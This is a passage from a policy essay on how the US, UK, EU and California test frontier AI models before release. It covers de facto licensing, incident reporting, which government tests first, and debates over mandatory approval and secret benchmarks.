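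Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which had published his argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But the government now sets a standard for models, influences who gets early access and has decided when at least one company could launch. After what happened to Anthropic, any developer that receives a "voluntary" request also has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

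Whether this is licensing depends on whether a developer could realistically have refused. No law required OpenAI to limit its launch, yet it complied while publicly objecting, which supports Conner's description. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic counts against it, because the department acted after the launch and over a particular security concern, and the models were back in under three weeks. One enforcement action and one request are also little evidence of a system. Conner's description does at least fit the events of June, and the developers had none of the protections that normally come with licensing, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

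In October, the administration's AI task force told developers to report and fix security incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this an obligation, but its statement named no penalty for noncompliance. On 3 December, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed to set deadlines under a separate, nonbinding accord. One deadline gives companies until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). This could make outside evaluation more common. But if each company picks and pays its own auditor, the conflict of interest remains, and four weeks leaves little time to negotiate good terms.

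### Which government tests first

Developers that work with both the American and the British institutes have to decide which one to give access to a new model first. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to AISI.

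A senior American official told *Politico* that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The security argument has some merit, since a model that can find unknown flaws in government systems is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each extra tester adds another way it could leak. But AISI is an allied government body that has tested American models since 2024, and the United States also benefits if AISI finds a problem that American testers missed.

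The order of access also affects how much time each government gets. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch. If American officials use their full 30 days first, AISI has ten days left, which would cover its light automated tests and little else. AISI would have all 40 days if both started at once, which is possible, since the two institutes tested models jointly in 2024.

The White House seems to have changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Two days later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models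 with foreign governments. The June order puts the American tests before release to "other trusted partners", so if officials count AISI as one of those partners, the United States still tests first.

### The European Union's rules

The EU has the most detailed expectations for outside evaluation. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. These tests are in addition to the developer's own. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, and when the developer searched early enough for qualified evaluators but found none. The developer then has to account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

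Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put the model on the market. They include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why they did not use an outside evaluator. The submission resembles the file a drug company sends to a regulator, except that the developer does not have to wait for approval. The public may see only a summary.

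The Commission can act once it has the report. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the law behind the Code, against developers of general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate the models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but it can use other ways to show that it complies.

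The testing incidents of summer 2026 may become the first major case under these powers. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a released model but not against a dangerous test of the same model a month earlier, even if only the test had harmed anyone.

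### California's "trust but verify"

California relies mainly on disclosure. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer must publish its safety policy and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

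*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, examines how to put the law into practice. According to the report, lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's answer is to let developers design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it. The evidence can inform stricter laws later. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

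So far, developers' claims have been trusted more than verified. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some contributors have an interest in the outcome, because one works at Transluce, which evaluates models, and another has since joined Anthropic. But the weakness they identify is real, as a state that receives only a developer's summary cannot tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. It would need its own evaluators, or access to reports that contain the items listed above.

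### Should release require approval?

None of these governments has a general rule that a leading model needs official approval before release. The main argument for such a rule is that a developer can decline a voluntary test when it expects a bad result, which is when testing matters most. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued in June that Trump's order had laid the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. An approval rule would also treat developers alike, so careful ones would not lose customers to a competitor that skipped the tests.

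Critics can reply that the tests are not good enough to decide who may sell a product. Carpenter and Ezell doubted in 2024 that AI met the conditions for an approval system, and Cotra's point about the lack of settled methods suggests that it still does not. A regulator that relied on today's tests would approve some dangerous models and hold back some harmless ones, and the public might take its approval as proof of safety. This is a good objection to certifying models as safe but a weaker one to compulsory testing, because a law could require every leading developer to undergo outside tests, publish the results and wait a fixed number of days, without anyone declaring the model safe.

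In the United States, either version would probably need an act of Congress. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully create a licensing system without a statute and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. But the lack of a statute gave less protection than this implied, since the Commerce Department soon used export controls to get two models withdrawn. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, along with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Under this plan, a developer could release a model unless the government objected. This is less demanding than requiring approval, and the government would not have to be sure that any model is safe.

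Supporters of voluntary testing point out that it already works without new laws. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made this case in May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with three more developers. The institute endorsed having developers share models with new capabilities a few weeks before launch, so that officials have time to prepare. It mainly feared that any regulatory "choke point" would eventually become a tool of political power for whichever administration inherited it. Voluntary testing can also adapt faster than a statute, which matters when a cyber benchmark can become too easy within months.

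The events of June support the fear but weaken the case for the proposed remedy. The administration used a power it found in existing law, with little explanation, while testing was still voluntary. Keeping the tests voluntary did not protect developers from political pressure. A statute that required published grounds and gave developers a right to go to court might protect them better. Voluntary testing also depends on goodwill, which can run out. Evaluators already report shorter testing windows, and a developer that is losing out to competitors for customers has a strong reason to shorten them again.

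People who disagree about approval often agree that the criteria should not be secret. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. Conner imagines an administration secretly approving one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other's. Developers who do not know which abilities would delay a launch also cannot plan for the delay or start on the safeguards early.

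The government can reasonably defend withholding some of the material. If officials published the benchmark's tasks, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer mean much. Detailed results might also show attackers which systems a model can break into. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, nonetheless wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he worries that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what they can do. Public benchmarks would let outsiders find faults like the misnamed file in InterCode, but a benchmark used to decide release needs at least some tasks that no developer has seen.

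Most of the framework could be public without revealing the test tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers can use to check whether their model is up for review. Officials could also publish a description of the threshold in words, the criteria for trusted partners, the deadline for a decision and the way to challenge it. OpenAI already publishes its thresholds in similar detail. Cleared assessors outside the NSA could receive the tasks, run an older model through them as a positive control and tell Congress whether the benchmark works.
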